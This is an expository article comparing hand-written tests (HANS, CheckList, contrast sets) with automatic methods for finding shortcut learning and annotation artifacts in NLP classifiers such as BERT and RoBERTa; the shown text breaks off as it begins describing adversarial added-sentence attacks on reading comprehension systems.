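# Finding shortcuts in language models: automatic discovery compared with tests written by people

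## What a shortcut is, and two ways to look for one

In machine learning, a shortcut is a decision rule that gives correct answers on data similar to a model's training data but fails on data that differ. Language models readily learn such rules because, in any large collection of text, some words happen to appear with the correct answer without bearing on it. Researchers can look for shortcuts by writing test sentences that would expose a weakness they suspect, or by using a program to search the data and the model for patterns that nobody specified in advance. They disagree about which method finds more shortcuts and which findings to trust.

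Most of the evidence comes from text classification, the task of giving each text one label from a fixed list, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Since the late 2010s, the usual method has been fine-tuning, in which developers take a network already trained on a huge body of general text and train it further on labelled examples of the task. Google released BERT in 2018, having trained it to predict blanked-out words in general text. In 2019, Facebook retrained the same design on more text and called the result RoBERTa. To turn either network into a classifier, developers add a small final layer that converts the network's numerical summary of a text into a label.

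In natural language inference (NLI), each example is a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, with a label for whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open ("neutral"). "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors", contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch" and is neutral towards "Some puppies are running to catch a stick". *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman et al., 2015) introduced the first large dataset for the task, the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI). Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk received an image caption as the premise and wrote hypotheses for the three labels, which yielded about 570,000 pairs (*Lost in Inference*, 2024). *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) followed with MultiNLI (MNLI), which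 has 433,000 examples from ten genres of written and spoken English.

### The definition

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut as a rule for mapping inputs to labels that fits the training data and works on fresh examples from the same source (in distribution), but performs poorly on data from a different source (out of distribution). This differs from overfitting, where a model does badly even on fresh examples from the same source, and from the solution the model's developers intended, which also works out of distribution.

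The second condition depends on which out-of-distribution data the tester picks. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the shapes moved, so it had learned position. It could have classified the training pictures equally well by shape or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A tester can't distinguish these three rules using only pictures that follow the training pattern. Moving the shapes reveals whether a network relies on position, but the tester has to vary their sizes to find out whether it counts white pixels.

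*Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Sridhar and colleagues, 2021) describes a common example for text, a sentiment classifier whose training data mention the film director Steven Spielberg mostly in positive reviews. The classifier learns to associate his name with praise. Given a review that calls him "a great spinner of a yarn" but complains that he fell flat this time, it predicts "positive". Replacing "Spielberg" with "Lee" or "Scott" changes the prediction to negative. The word "great" is still in the review, so the name must have made the difference.

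Spielberg appears in that paper's illustrations but not in its printed list of discovered shortcuts. The example has a firmer source in an earlier paper, *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (Wang and Culotta, 2020; this is Zhao Wang, not the Tianlu Wang of the later paper). Wang and Culotta fitted a simple classifier to film reviews, one that gives every word a weight and adds the weights up. The words with large positive weights included "enjoyable" and "masterpiece", which are genuine features, but also "animated" and "spielberg". The word "seagal", from the martial-arts actor Steven Seagal, had a larger negative weight than "failure".

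### Why test accuracy hides the problem

Developers normally hold back a random part of their dataset, often a fifth, and report accuracy on that part. Suppose that 90 of every 100 reviews naming Spielberg are positive. A classifier that labels all of these reviews positive because of the name will be right about 90% of the time in both the training set and the test set, because the split is random, so the shortcut raises the test score. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026), on fake news and sarcasm detection, also points out that the shortcut is equally present in both parts of the standard 80/20 split.

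Two groups showed in 2018 how large this effect can be. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, and Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, deleted the premises from NLI datasets and trained classifiers on the hypotheses alone. Without a premise the task makes no sense, since nobody can say whether "There are animals outdoors" follows without knowing what it should follow from. A classifier with nothing to go on could do no better than always give the most frequent label, which is right about a third of the time. These classifiers did far better (figures are percentages of correct labels):

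| Dataset | Most frequent label | Gururangan and colleagues | Poliak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3 | 67.0 | 69.0 |
| MNLI, same genres as in training | 35.4 | 53.9 | 55.5 |
| MNLI, other genres | 35.2 | 52.3 | 55.2 |

The MNLI figures from Poliak and colleagues come from the development set, and the others come from test sets. Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, a simple off-the-shelf program that treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words and adjacent word pairs. Poliak and colleagues used a neural sentence encoder on ten datasets and beat the most-frequent-label baseline on six. One of those six asks, for instance, whether the participants in an event were sentient. Their model scored 86.6 percent on it without seeing the premise, while the best published result was 80.6 percent. They hesitate to call this a flaw, because a reader also knows without any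 premise that experts are sentient and campaigns are not.

A high hypothesis-only score shows that the hypotheses contain cues. It does not reveal which cues, as the survey *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020) points out, so both groups went on to count words. Poliak and colleagues computed, for each word w and label l, the share of hypotheses containing w that carry l:

p(l | w) = count(w, l) / count(w)

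In SNLI, for the label "contradiction", the share was 1.00 for "Nobody", 0.91 for "asleep", 0.88 for "sleeping" and 0.84 for "cat".

Gururangan and colleagues trace such words to the habits of crowd workers who had to write many hypotheses quickly. To contradict a caption, a worker could negate it or say that the person in the picture was sleeping, which rules out any activity. Cats probably appear in contradictions because many captions were about dogs. For an entailed hypothesis, workers replaced a specific word with a general one ("animal" for "dog", "instrument" for "guitar") or dropped the number and gender of the people. For a neutral one, they added a purpose, a cause or an adjective that could not be inferred from the caption. These habits also affected length. The median neutral hypothesis had nine words or punctuation marks, while 60 percent of the entailed ones had seven or fewer.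 The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits, because the sample answers for the two dogs in the field already contain "animals", "outdoors" and a purpose clause.

Gururangan and colleagues call the resulting patterns annotation artifacts. Each example is fine on its own. "Nobody is outside" does contradict a caption about a crowded street, and the problem is only how often such sentences carry the same label. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) therefore argue, in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, that people cannot catch artifacts by reading examples one at a time. Grammaticality can also be an artifact. In another of the ten datasets, Poliak and colleagues sampled hypotheses that their model had labelled correctly and found that 88 percent of the entailed ones were grammatical, compared with only 20 percent of the others. Hypotheses written by a language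 model instead of crowd workers have artifacts too. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), a BERT classifier trained only on SNLI hypotheses scored 72 percent on SNLI and 88 percent on hypotheses written by GPT-4.

### The pattern, its use and the harm

Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into "easy" examples, which fastText had labelled correctly from the hypothesis alone, and "hard" ones, which it had not. The best of three NLI models given both sentences scored 93.4 percent on the easy examples and 72.7 percent on the hard ones. They concluded that such models "rely heavily" on artifacts, which is a weaker claim than that the models do not reason about the two sentences at all.

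The gap suggests that the model uses artifacts, but the model also scored 72.7 on the hard part. That part consists of fastText's mistakes, so a model that only reproduced fastText's guesses would score zero on it. Hard examples may also be difficult for reasons unrelated to artifacts. The hypothesis-only experiment measures patterns in the dataset, not whether a model uses them when it also sees the premise. A model that gets both sentences may still learn to compare them.

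Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether NLI models ignore the premise. They picked examples that a classifier had labelled correctly from the hypothesis alone or that a simple bag-of-words model had got right. They then kept each hypothesis and rewrote its premise by hand to change the correct label. For example, "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicts a premise that puts the girl in a green field, but is entailed by the rewritten premise, which puts her in the Sahara. A model that relied only on the hypothesis would keep giving the old label. On 300 such SNLI examples, a fine-tuned RoBERTa gave the new correct label 76 to 90 percent of the time for five of the six kinds of label change. For the sixth, from neutral to entailment, it did so only 42 percent of the time, so the paper's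 title is somewhat stronger than its data support. On another 300 examples from a related task, accuracy was about 75 percent.

In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) ran a less laborious version of the experiment on ten datasets. They took pairs for which a model had predicted entailment or contradiction, replaced the premise with one drawn at random from another example, and counted how often the prediction changed. It should nearly always change, because two unrelated sentences are neutral towards each other. Their results are less reassuring than Srikanth and Rudinger's. Some models ignore part of the input, and whether they do depends mainly on the dataset. A strong pattern in the data did not reliably predict that a model would use it.

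A deployed model can use a shortcut for years and do little harm if the texts it receives keep resembling its training data. Harm occurs when the pattern no longer predicts the correct label, as would happen if Spielberg made a bad film, or when the errors fall on particular people. Geirhos and colleagues recount two cases from other researchers and the press. A pneumonia detector did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new hospitals because it had learned to recognise the hospital (from a metal token on the scan, for example) and combined that with the hospital's pneumonia rate. Amazon's experimental hiring tool favoured men, and removing applicants' names did not fix this because the names of women's colleges also revealed gender. For text classifiers, the evidence of harm is often weaker. Wang and Culotta warn that a toxicity filter may flag harmless comments that mention an ethnic group,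 because such groups are often the targets of abuse, but they present this as a possibility, not a documented case.

### The dispute

Wang and colleagues object to the way most researchers had looked for shortcuts, which was to define a few patterns, based on a hunch or on reading a model's errors, and test for those. Their examples include HANS, whose test sentences target syntactic rules of thumb in NLI, and CheckList, a procedure for writing tests of a model's behaviour. In their view, this approach takes a lot of expertise and effort and covers only a few patterns, each tied to one task. A program that starts from the words a model relies on might find "Spielberg" without anyone having thought of film directors. Feng and colleagues support this complaint with a more general argument that if people could write down every test a model needs to pass, they would already have a set of rules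 that solves the task and would not need the model.

Others worry that an automatic search cannot distinguish the patterns that matter from those that don't. Geirhos and colleagues observe that a network cannot infer from its training data which of several equally successful rules its developers intended. A program that looks only at the same data cannot either. For example, "delicious" predicts praise in restaurant reviews and "Spielberg" predicts praise in film reviews, and each word is rare in the other kind of review. Their statistics look alike, but only "delicious" expresses an opinion. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty. They had no correct list of shortcuts to score their method against, so they asked paid annotators to judge its output. Wang and Culotta needed people to label 200 to 300 words as spurious or genuine before their program could sort the rest. The more recent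 *UNMASK* (2026) has a language model propose the candidate patterns, so a machine now makes a judgement that still has to be made.

Either approach can make two kinds of error. It can miss a shortcut that the model relies on, or it can raise a false alarm by reporting a pattern that is a genuine feature or that the model doesn't use. The hypothesis-only baseline can make both errors on SNLI. Treating its high score as proof that a given model ignores premises would have raised a false alarm about most of the examples on which Srikanth and Rudinger tested RoBERTa. The baseline also misses shortcuts that involve the premise. When Feng and colleagues gave a hypothesis-only BERT classifier the last noun of the premise as well, its accuracy rose from 70.1 to 74.6 percent, and it solved 15 percent of the examples that had counted as hard. It did so using patterns such as a "camera" in the premise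 and a crying boy in the hypothesis, which a classifier that sees only hypotheses could not have found.

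## The case for tests written by people

A person who knows NLI can often guess a shortcut that involves both sentences of a pair. For instance, a model might predict entailment whenever all the words of the hypothesis also appear in the premise. The pair "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor" would expose that shortcut, because the sentences share every word but neither follows from the other.

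The main strength of a test written by a person is that its author decides in advance what a failure would mean. She names the rule the model may be following, writes sentences on which that rule gives the wrong answer, and controls the wording so that little else can explain the error. She knows the correct label because she wrote each sentence to have it. She needs neither the training data nor access to the model's internals, so she can test a product that a company offers only over the internet. She can also test a requirement that no dataset covers. For example, a program that detects duplicate questions should give the same answer when the order of the two questions is reversed, but nobody can check this with a dataset that lists each pair only once.

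### HANS

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models trained on MNLI follow three simple rules, or heuristics, each of which predicts "entailment" too often. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* introduces HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a test set they built to check for these rules. The last two columns show how many MNLI training pairs each rule labels correctly and incorrectly.

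| Heuristic | A premise entails... | Pair on which the rule fails | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any hypothesis made of words from the premise | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 | 261 |
| Subsequence | any unbroken stretch of the premise | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 1,274 | 72 |
| Constituent | any complete phrase or clause in the premise's grammatical structure | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 1,004 | 58 |

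The rules are nested because a clause of the premise, such as "the artist slept", is also an unbroken stretch of the premise, and any such stretch consists of words from the premise. Examples counted under a narrower rule are therefore also counted under the broader ones.

The counts show why a model might learn these rules. If it predicts entailment for every training pair with full word overlap, it is right on 89 percent of them. Of the 261 counterexamples, 133 have a negation in the premise that is missing from the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could handle these with a second shortcut, based on negation, and keep the overlap rule. That leaves 128 pairs, such as "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" and "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency", in a training set of almost 393,000. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (Zhang and Pavlick,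 2025) later reported nearly the same counts, with 2,139 pairs that support the overlap rule and 241 that contradict it.

McCoy and colleagues conjectured that any NLI dataset written by crowd workers would have this imbalance. Word overlap still predicts labels in at least one much newer dataset, *SEA-NLI* (2026), which covers Southeast Asian culture. Its developers tried a rule that uses only the number of words the two sentences share. The rule predicts entailment for high overlap, contradiction for medium and neutral for low. On the unfiltered data it reached a weighted F1 score of 57 out of 100 (a measure that reflects both wrong and missed labels). Filtering lowered the score to 54 on the normal version of the dataset and 40 on the hard version.

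For each heuristic, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates on which it gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 examples from each template, or 10,000 per heuristic and 30,000 in all. One template for the subsequence heuristic pairs the premise "The [noun 1] [preposition] the [noun 2] [verb]" with the hypothesis "The [noun 2] [verb]", as in "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran". The correct label is non-entailment whichever words fill the slots. HANS uses only the labels "entailment" and "non-entailment", because the line between neutral and contradiction was often unclear for these sentences. A model's "neutral" and "contradiction" answers both count as non-entailment.

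McCoy and colleagues used two controls to rule out other explanations for a model's errors. First, they chose a vocabulary in which any noun can plausibly be the subject of any verb or the object of any transitive verb. Otherwise, the templates could turn "The student read the book" into "The book read the student", and a model could reject the hypothesis simply because it is absurd. Second, they used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MNLI's training data in each construction that a template uses. For example, "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", but a model can only learn this from examples in which a whole clause follows "believed".

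They tested four models trained on MNLI: one that ignores word order, one that reads the words in sequence, one that receives the grammatical structure of each sentence, and BERT. All four were almost always right where the heuristics give the right answer, but in most cases their accuracy was under 10 percent where the heuristics give the wrong one, although guessing would score 50. BERT, which scored 84 percent on MNLI's own test set, did best on the overlap pairs, but its results varied. It got 39 percent of the conjunction examples right ("The actor and the doctor saw the artist" does not entail "The actor saw the doctor") and none of those that swap subject and object. Given "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced", it rejected "The doctor resigned" about half the time and never rejected "The lawyer danced".

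Difficulty alone would not explain the models' errors on HANS, nearly all of which were on non-entailment examples. McCoy and colleagues gave a sample of the sentences to crowd workers, who averaged 76 percent, and to three linguists, who averaged 97 percent. The crowd workers' average excludes 105 participants who failed simple control questions. Crowd workers in another study had scored 92 percent on MNLI, so HANS is harder for people too. But the workers tested on HANS did about equally well on both labels, scoring 75 percent on entailment and 77 percent on non-entailment.

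### CheckList

HANS covers one task and three rules that models could reasonably be suspected of following. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduces CheckList, a procedure meant to work for any task. It is adapted from software engineering, where testers check a program's outputs on chosen inputs without looking at its code. CheckList comes with free software. The tester fills in a matrix whose rows are capabilities that most language tasks require. The paper suggests ten to start with: vocabulary, taxonomy (synonyms and antonyms), robustness to typos, named entities, fairness, the order of events, negation, coreference (who "he" and "she" refer to), semantic roles (who did what to whom) and logic.

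The columns are three types of test. A minimum functionality test is a set of simple sentences with known labels, aimed at one behaviour. An invariance test makes a change that should not matter, such as replacing "Sharon" with "Erin" in a tweet about airport staff, and counts how often the prediction changes. A directional expectation test makes a change whose effect the tester can predict. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet addressed to an airline should not make the predicted sentiment more positive. Invariance and directional tests compare a model's predictions before and after the change, so testers can run them on unlabelled text.

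To produce many cases at once, the tester writes a template. One of those for negation is "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}." Suppose the tester supplies two negations ("didn't" and "can't say I"), two positive verbs ("love" and "like") and three things ("food", "flight" and "service"). The software combines every choice with every other, which gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 sentences:

- I didn't love the food. / the flight. / the service.
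- I didn't like the food. / the flight. / the service.
- I can't say I love the food. / the flight. / the service.
- I can't say I like the food. / the flight. / the service.

All twelve sentences are negative. If a model labelled three of them positive or neutral, its failure rate would be 25 percent. A fourth thing, such as "seat", would add four more sentences. To find more words for a slot, the tester can mask it and use RoBERTa to suggest fillers. For "I really {mask} the flight", it suggests "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret", which the tester sorts into positive and negative lists. Google's commercial sentiment service failed 76.4 percent of the cases in the negation test that illustrates this template.

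Ribeiro and colleagues tested that service and its counterparts from Microsoft and Amazon in November 2019, and got similar results the following April. They also tested BERT and RoBERTa after fine-tuning on sentences from film reviews. The table gives some of the failure rates in percent.

| Test | Example | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral sentence | "That is a private aircraft." | 0.0 | 7.6 | 4.8 | 94.6 | 81.8 |
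| Add a negative phrase | "You are lame." | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |
| Change a place name | "San Jose" to "Denver" | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Opinion that changed over time | "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it." | 41.0 | 36.6 | 42.2 | 18.8 | 11.0 |
| Negated negative word | "The food is not poor." | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| Negation at the end | "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |

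These failures did not show up in the usual accuracy figures. BERT was right on 91.5 percent of the sentences in the film-review benchmark that contain a negation, and RoBERTa on 93.9 percent. Such sentences usually contain other clues to the right answer, which a template can leave out.

A reading comprehension test comes closer to identifying a particular shortcut. Ribeiro and colleagues gave a BERT model short texts such as "John is not a doctor, Mary is." and asked "Who is a doctor?" When the woman was the doctor, the model wrongly named the man 89.1 percent of the time. With the male and female names swapped, it wrongly named the woman only 3.2 percent of the time. For "secretary", however, it wrongly named the man 4.0 percent of the time and the woman 60.5 percent. The grammar was the same throughout, so the model must have used the association between gender and occupation. The paired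 failure rates are much more informative than a single rate, because a model that simply ignored "not" would do equally badly with either arrangement of names.

### Do testers find more with CheckList?

In one of their two user studies, Ribeiro and colleagues spent about five hours with the Microsoft team responsible for the sentiment service in the table. The team already tested its model on public and in-house benchmarks, including one for negation, and added new examples after customers reported bugs. During the session, the team thought of about 30 tests, had time to implement about 20, and found many bugs it hadn't known about. Some of its ideas were also new to Ribeiro and colleagues, such as hashtags like "#IHateYou" and implied negation ("I wish it was good"). This is encouraging but weak evidence, because Ribeiro and colleagues had designed CheckList and ran the session themselves,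 did not report how many bugs the team found, and did not compare the session with five more hours of the team's usual testing.

The other study did have a comparison. Eighteen people with some experience of language technology, eight from industry and ten from universities, spent two hours testing a BERT model that detects duplicate questions on the website Quora. Ribeiro and colleagues divided them into three equal groups. One received no guidance, another received short descriptions of the capabilities, and the last also received the template tools. The averages were:

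| | No guidance | Capabilities | Capabilities and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198.0 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs rated 3 or higher out of 5 for severity | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the gain came from the list, which raised the number of serious bugs from 2.2 to 5.5. The templates made each test about forty times as large but added less than one more serious bug. The testers rated the severity of their own findings, but a new participant who had written no tests gave nearly identical totals. The numbers are rough because each group had six people. The study compares people who had a list with people who had none, so it cannot show whether a program searching the same model for two hours would have found more.

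### Testing only what someone imagines

The most obvious objection is that people only write tests for weaknesses they have thought of. In the user study, testers without guidance covered only about three capabilities. Prompts partly solve this problem, since a page of them more than doubled that number, but somebody had to think of the prompts too. Ribeiro and colleagues call their list a starting point, and the Microsoft team proposed capabilities that were not on it, such as handling texts of different lengths. A tester using the matrix would find "Spielberg" only if she happened to try the names of film directors.

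People who write tests can use data to support their guesses about shortcuts, as in HANS. McCoy and colleagues derived their heuristics from linguistics and from the way existing models represent sentences, then checked them against counts in MNLI. Their guesses therefore rest on more than intuition, but this method doesn't reveal how many equally good guesses they missed.

A model that passes all its tests may still rely on a shortcut. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) say that their own hand-written tests have "only negative predictive power", meaning that a failure reveals a problem but a pass cannot confirm that there is none. They point out that ordinary test sets have the same limitation. This is an argument against using a suite of written tests to certify a model, but not against using one to find faults.

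### Are templates too artificial?

People rarely write sentences like "The lawyer by the actor ran", so a model could fail on them because they are strange and still handle the sentences that users send it. CheckList partly avoids this problem because many of its invariance and directional tests alter real tweets. The problem also applies less to its simple sentences, since unusual grammar can hardly explain why a system misreads "The food is not poor".

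Gardner and colleagues use real items from a dataset's test set instead of templates. Experts edit each item slightly, usually so that the correct label changes. For example, in a sentence about the order of two events, they change "once she was picked as a NASA astronaut" to "before she was picked". The original and its edited versions form a contrast set, and a model is consistent on the set only if it gets every item right. The edits leave most of the sentence unchanged, including any artifact in it, so a model that relies on the artifact will give its old answer. Srikanth and Rudinger later used a similar approach to rewrite NLI premises.

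Gardner and colleagues edited test items by hand for ten datasets, usually to change the correct label. For many of the datasets, one person could produce about 1,000 items in a week, and models scored up to 25 percent lower on the edited items than on the original tests. This is much more work than filling in a template, but they doubted that a program could do it, because in most cases a program would already have to be able to do the task to change the correct label reliably. They also advise against looking at a model's answers while editing, because this would bias the edits towards that model's quirks. A search that starts from the words a particular model relies on has the same bias, though that may not be a disadvantage for someone who only wants to repair that model.

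### Failures with more than one cause

The neutral sentences in the CheckList table show that a failure rate can mislead. BERT failed on 94.6 percent of them, but its training data had only positive and negative labels. Ribeiro and colleagues counted a prediction as neutral when the model's probability for "positive" lay between one third and two thirds. BERT's failures on these sentences reflect the lack of a neutral label in its training data more than gaps in its vocabulary.

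HANS has a similar gap because every pair in it has full word overlap, so there are no comparable sentences without overlap to serve as a control. A model that answered "entailment" to any short sentence about doctors and lawyers would get the same scores as one that followed the overlap rule. The models' high accuracy on MNLI makes it unlikely that they prefer entailment everywhere, but it doesn't rule out a preference limited to sentences of this kind. McCoy and colleagues accordingly conclude that the models behaved in a way "consistent with" the heuristics.

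Zhang and Pavlick's experiment makes the overlap explanation more convincing. They fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on MNLI, then trained it further on a set in which every entailed pair had full overlap and no other pair did. As this further training went on, accuracy on the HANS pairs where overlap misleads fell towards zero. HANS can therefore detect the overlap rule in a model deliberately trained to use it, but this does not prove that every low score has that cause.

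When a model follows a shortcut, the fault may lie in its training data or in its design. In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) propose an experiment to distinguish these causes. They train a model on the original dataset and measure its accuracy on the original test set and on a challenge set, which contains examples written to expose a weakness. They then fine-tune the model briefly on a small number of challenge examples and measure both accuracies again. If the model now does well on both sets, the original data probably lacked such examples. If neither score changes, the model seems unable to learn what the challenge set requires. If accuracy on the original test set falls, the two datasets conflict in some way, and the reason needs further investigation.

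They applied this to five NLI "stress tests" that Aakanksha Naik and colleagues published in 2018, using two models older than BERT. One stress test adds "and true is true" to each hypothesis, and another adds "and false is not true", to see whether the word "not" triggers "contradiction". On both, fine-tuning one of the models on 100 examples closed more than 90 percent of the gap between its original and challenge scores, with no loss on MNLI. Fine-tuning hardly helped on the tests with misspelled words or very long premises.

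On the stress test for arithmetic, the same model closed the whole gap after 100 examples but got much worse on MNLI. It could hardly have learned arithmetic from so few examples. Liu and colleagues found that the test, which people had written to expose shortcuts, contained shortcuts itself. Of the hypotheses, 35 percent contained "more than" or "less than", and 95 percent of those had the label "neutral". Three rules of this sort were enough to score over 80 percent.

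### Learning to pass the test

Developers can train a model on the kind of sentences it will face. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new examples with the structure of HANS to MNLI's training data, an increase of about 8 percent, and retrained all four models. Nearly all the HANS scores were then very high, except on sentences that the model without word order cannot tell apart. BERT's accuracy on MNLI barely changed, going from 84.1 to 84.4 percent. A high HANS score after such training would mean little if the models had merely memorised the templates.

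McCoy and colleagues repeated the training without some types of example, then tested the models on those types. BERT did well on sentences that open with an adverb, where it had to learn that "Certainly the lawyers resigned" entails "The lawyers resigned" and that "Probably the lawyers resigned" does not. It did much worse on other types. When the training left out sentences like "Because the banker ran, ..." and "Unless the senators ran, ...", BERT was right on 100 percent of the "unless" examples, where the opening clause is not entailed, and on 3 percent of the "because" examples, where it is. It had evidently learned to answer "non-entailment" to both. Before the extra training, BERT had been right on all the "because" examples, so the training had replaced a crude rule of answering "entailment" with an equally crude rule of answering "non-entailment".

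The extra data helped BERT on sentences from outside HANS. McCoy and colleagues tested it on another group's set of comparisons, such as whether a cat is nastier than a dog. BERT improved dramatically on the short sentences and modestly on the long ones. It had learned something more general than the thirty templates, but it had not fully learned the meaning of "because".

The same trade-off occurs in other tasks. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) describes inoculating a RoBERTa table-inference model by training it further on 100 to 300 altered examples. This raised its accuracy on altered test items but lowered its accuracy on the original test sets. A hand-written suite loses much of its value once developers train on it, so it is sensible to hold some tests back and write new ones. Templates can quickly produce new sentences, but someone still has to think of new kinds of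 sentence to test.

### Variation between training runs

Test results can also vary between copies of the same model. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the random starting weights of the small final layer and the order of the training examples. All 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent on MNLI's development set. On the HANS pairs where full word overlap wrongly suggests entailment, scores ranged from 5 to 55 percent. The table shows the percentage correct for each type of sentence and adds the BERT model from the original HANS paper.

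| Pair (the premise does not entail the hypothesis) | Original BERT | Lowest of 100 | Highest of 100 | Mean of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The senators mentioned the artist" / "The artist mentioned the senators" | 0 | 0 | 66 | 19 |
| "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" / "The doctors saw the manager" | 25 | 4 | 76 | 41 |
| "The actors called the banker who the tourists saw" / "The banker called the tourists" | 18 | 9 | 67 | 33 |
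| "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" / "The presidents saw the tourists" | 39 | 12 | 72 | 45 |
| "The senators were helped by the managers" / "The senators helped the managers" | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 |

The original paper's score of zero on swapped subjects and objects, probably its most striking result, was partly due to chance. Chance does not explain its zero on passive sentences, since no run got more than 4 percent of them right. Scores for the other two heuristics were also low in every run, at most 14 percent on subsequence pairs and 24 percent on constituent pairs where the heuristic gives the wrong answer. The general finding about BERT still holds, but a claim about one sentence type requires results from several runs.

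*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up in which other researchers split the 100 models into two groups by their scores on overlap pairs. One group used grammar with some success, and the other treated sentences as unordered collections of words. The weights of the two groups lay in separate regions, each with its own low point in training error. Random details of training apparently led BERT towards one solution or the other.

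This variation is a reason to distrust a single HANS score, but it is also one of the best arguments for having HANS. The 100 models scored almost the same on MNLI, so a developer who looked only at that benchmark might have released any of them. Searching the training data could not have revealed the differences either, because all the models were trained on the same data.

### Newer models

The commercial failure rates are about seven years old, and the companies have had plenty of time to fix those bugs. Those rates are now historical, as are the scores of the four models in the original HANS paper. BERT itself hasn't changed, though, and in *UNMASK* ordinary fine-tuned BERT still averaged 9.5 percent on the misleading overlap pairs.

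The evidence on large language models is limited. There appears to be no published HANS or CheckList score for any frontier model of 2026. Developers rarely report such scores. *Lost in Inference*, from late 2024, found that GPT-3's was the only major language model release that had included a score on any NLI benchmark.

*Lost in Inference* tested Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and three Mistral models on five NLI benchmarks, including HANS. These were base models, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants. With no solved examples in the prompt, they did poorly on HANS. A single example helped considerably, and the gains levelled off at around ten. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) had reported the same pattern for a model with 530 billion parameters, which started at chance level. Memorised test items are an unlikely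 explanation, because *Lost in Inference* found almost no HANS sentences in the training text it checked. But the solved examples came from the benchmarks' own data, so they may have shown the models what sort of sentence to expect.

Small models can still do badly on HANS even with examples in the prompt. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 1B, an instruction-tuned model with one billion parameters, scored 52.3 percent using the prompt and examples from *Lost in Inference*. This score is hard to interpret because a model that follows the overlap rule and always answers "entailment" would score 50 percent, as would one that guesses at random. Without separate scores for the two labels, we can't tell whether Gemma is closer to following the rule or to guessing.

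Larger models still seem to rely on word overlap to some extent. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) examined NLI pairs containing metaphors and found that the instruction-tuned model Qwen2.5-72B tended to do better when premise and hypothesis shared more words. This is only a correlation, and pairs with little overlap may be harder for other reasons. The controlled wording of HANS was meant to remove this kind of doubt.

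Hand-written tests can also be used where benchmarks are scarce. In *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models* (2025), GPT-4 rated grammatical and ungrammatical sentences from 80 hand-built sets in English and Norwegian. On "across-the-board" extraction, a coordination construction (as in "what did Ann buy and Tom sell?"), it was right for 83 percent of the English sets but only 29 percent of the Norwegian ones. The sample is small, and GPT-4 dates from 2023. The test concerns grammar, not entailment, so the low Norwegian score does not show that GPT-4 used a shortcut. It does show a weakness that GPT-4's perfect scores on two other English constructions gave no reason to expect, and the testers found it without access to the model's training data.

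## Word-substitution and added-sentence attacks

CheckList's invariance tests apply a change that a tester picked, such as a different name in a tweet. In an attack, a person picks only a kind of change that should leave the correct answer the same, such as replacing a word with a synonym, and a program tries changes of that kind until one makes the model answer wrongly. The program can find failures that no tester would have thought of, but only within the kind of change the person allowed. Its results also depend on the person being right that such changes don't affect the correct answer.

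### Added sentences

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, attacked systems that answer questions about a paragraph from Wikipedia by copying a stretch of words from it. They suspected that these systems mostly looked for words that also appear in the question. They therefore added a sentence to the end of each paragraph that resembles the question without answering it. Their procedure, AddSent, has four steps:

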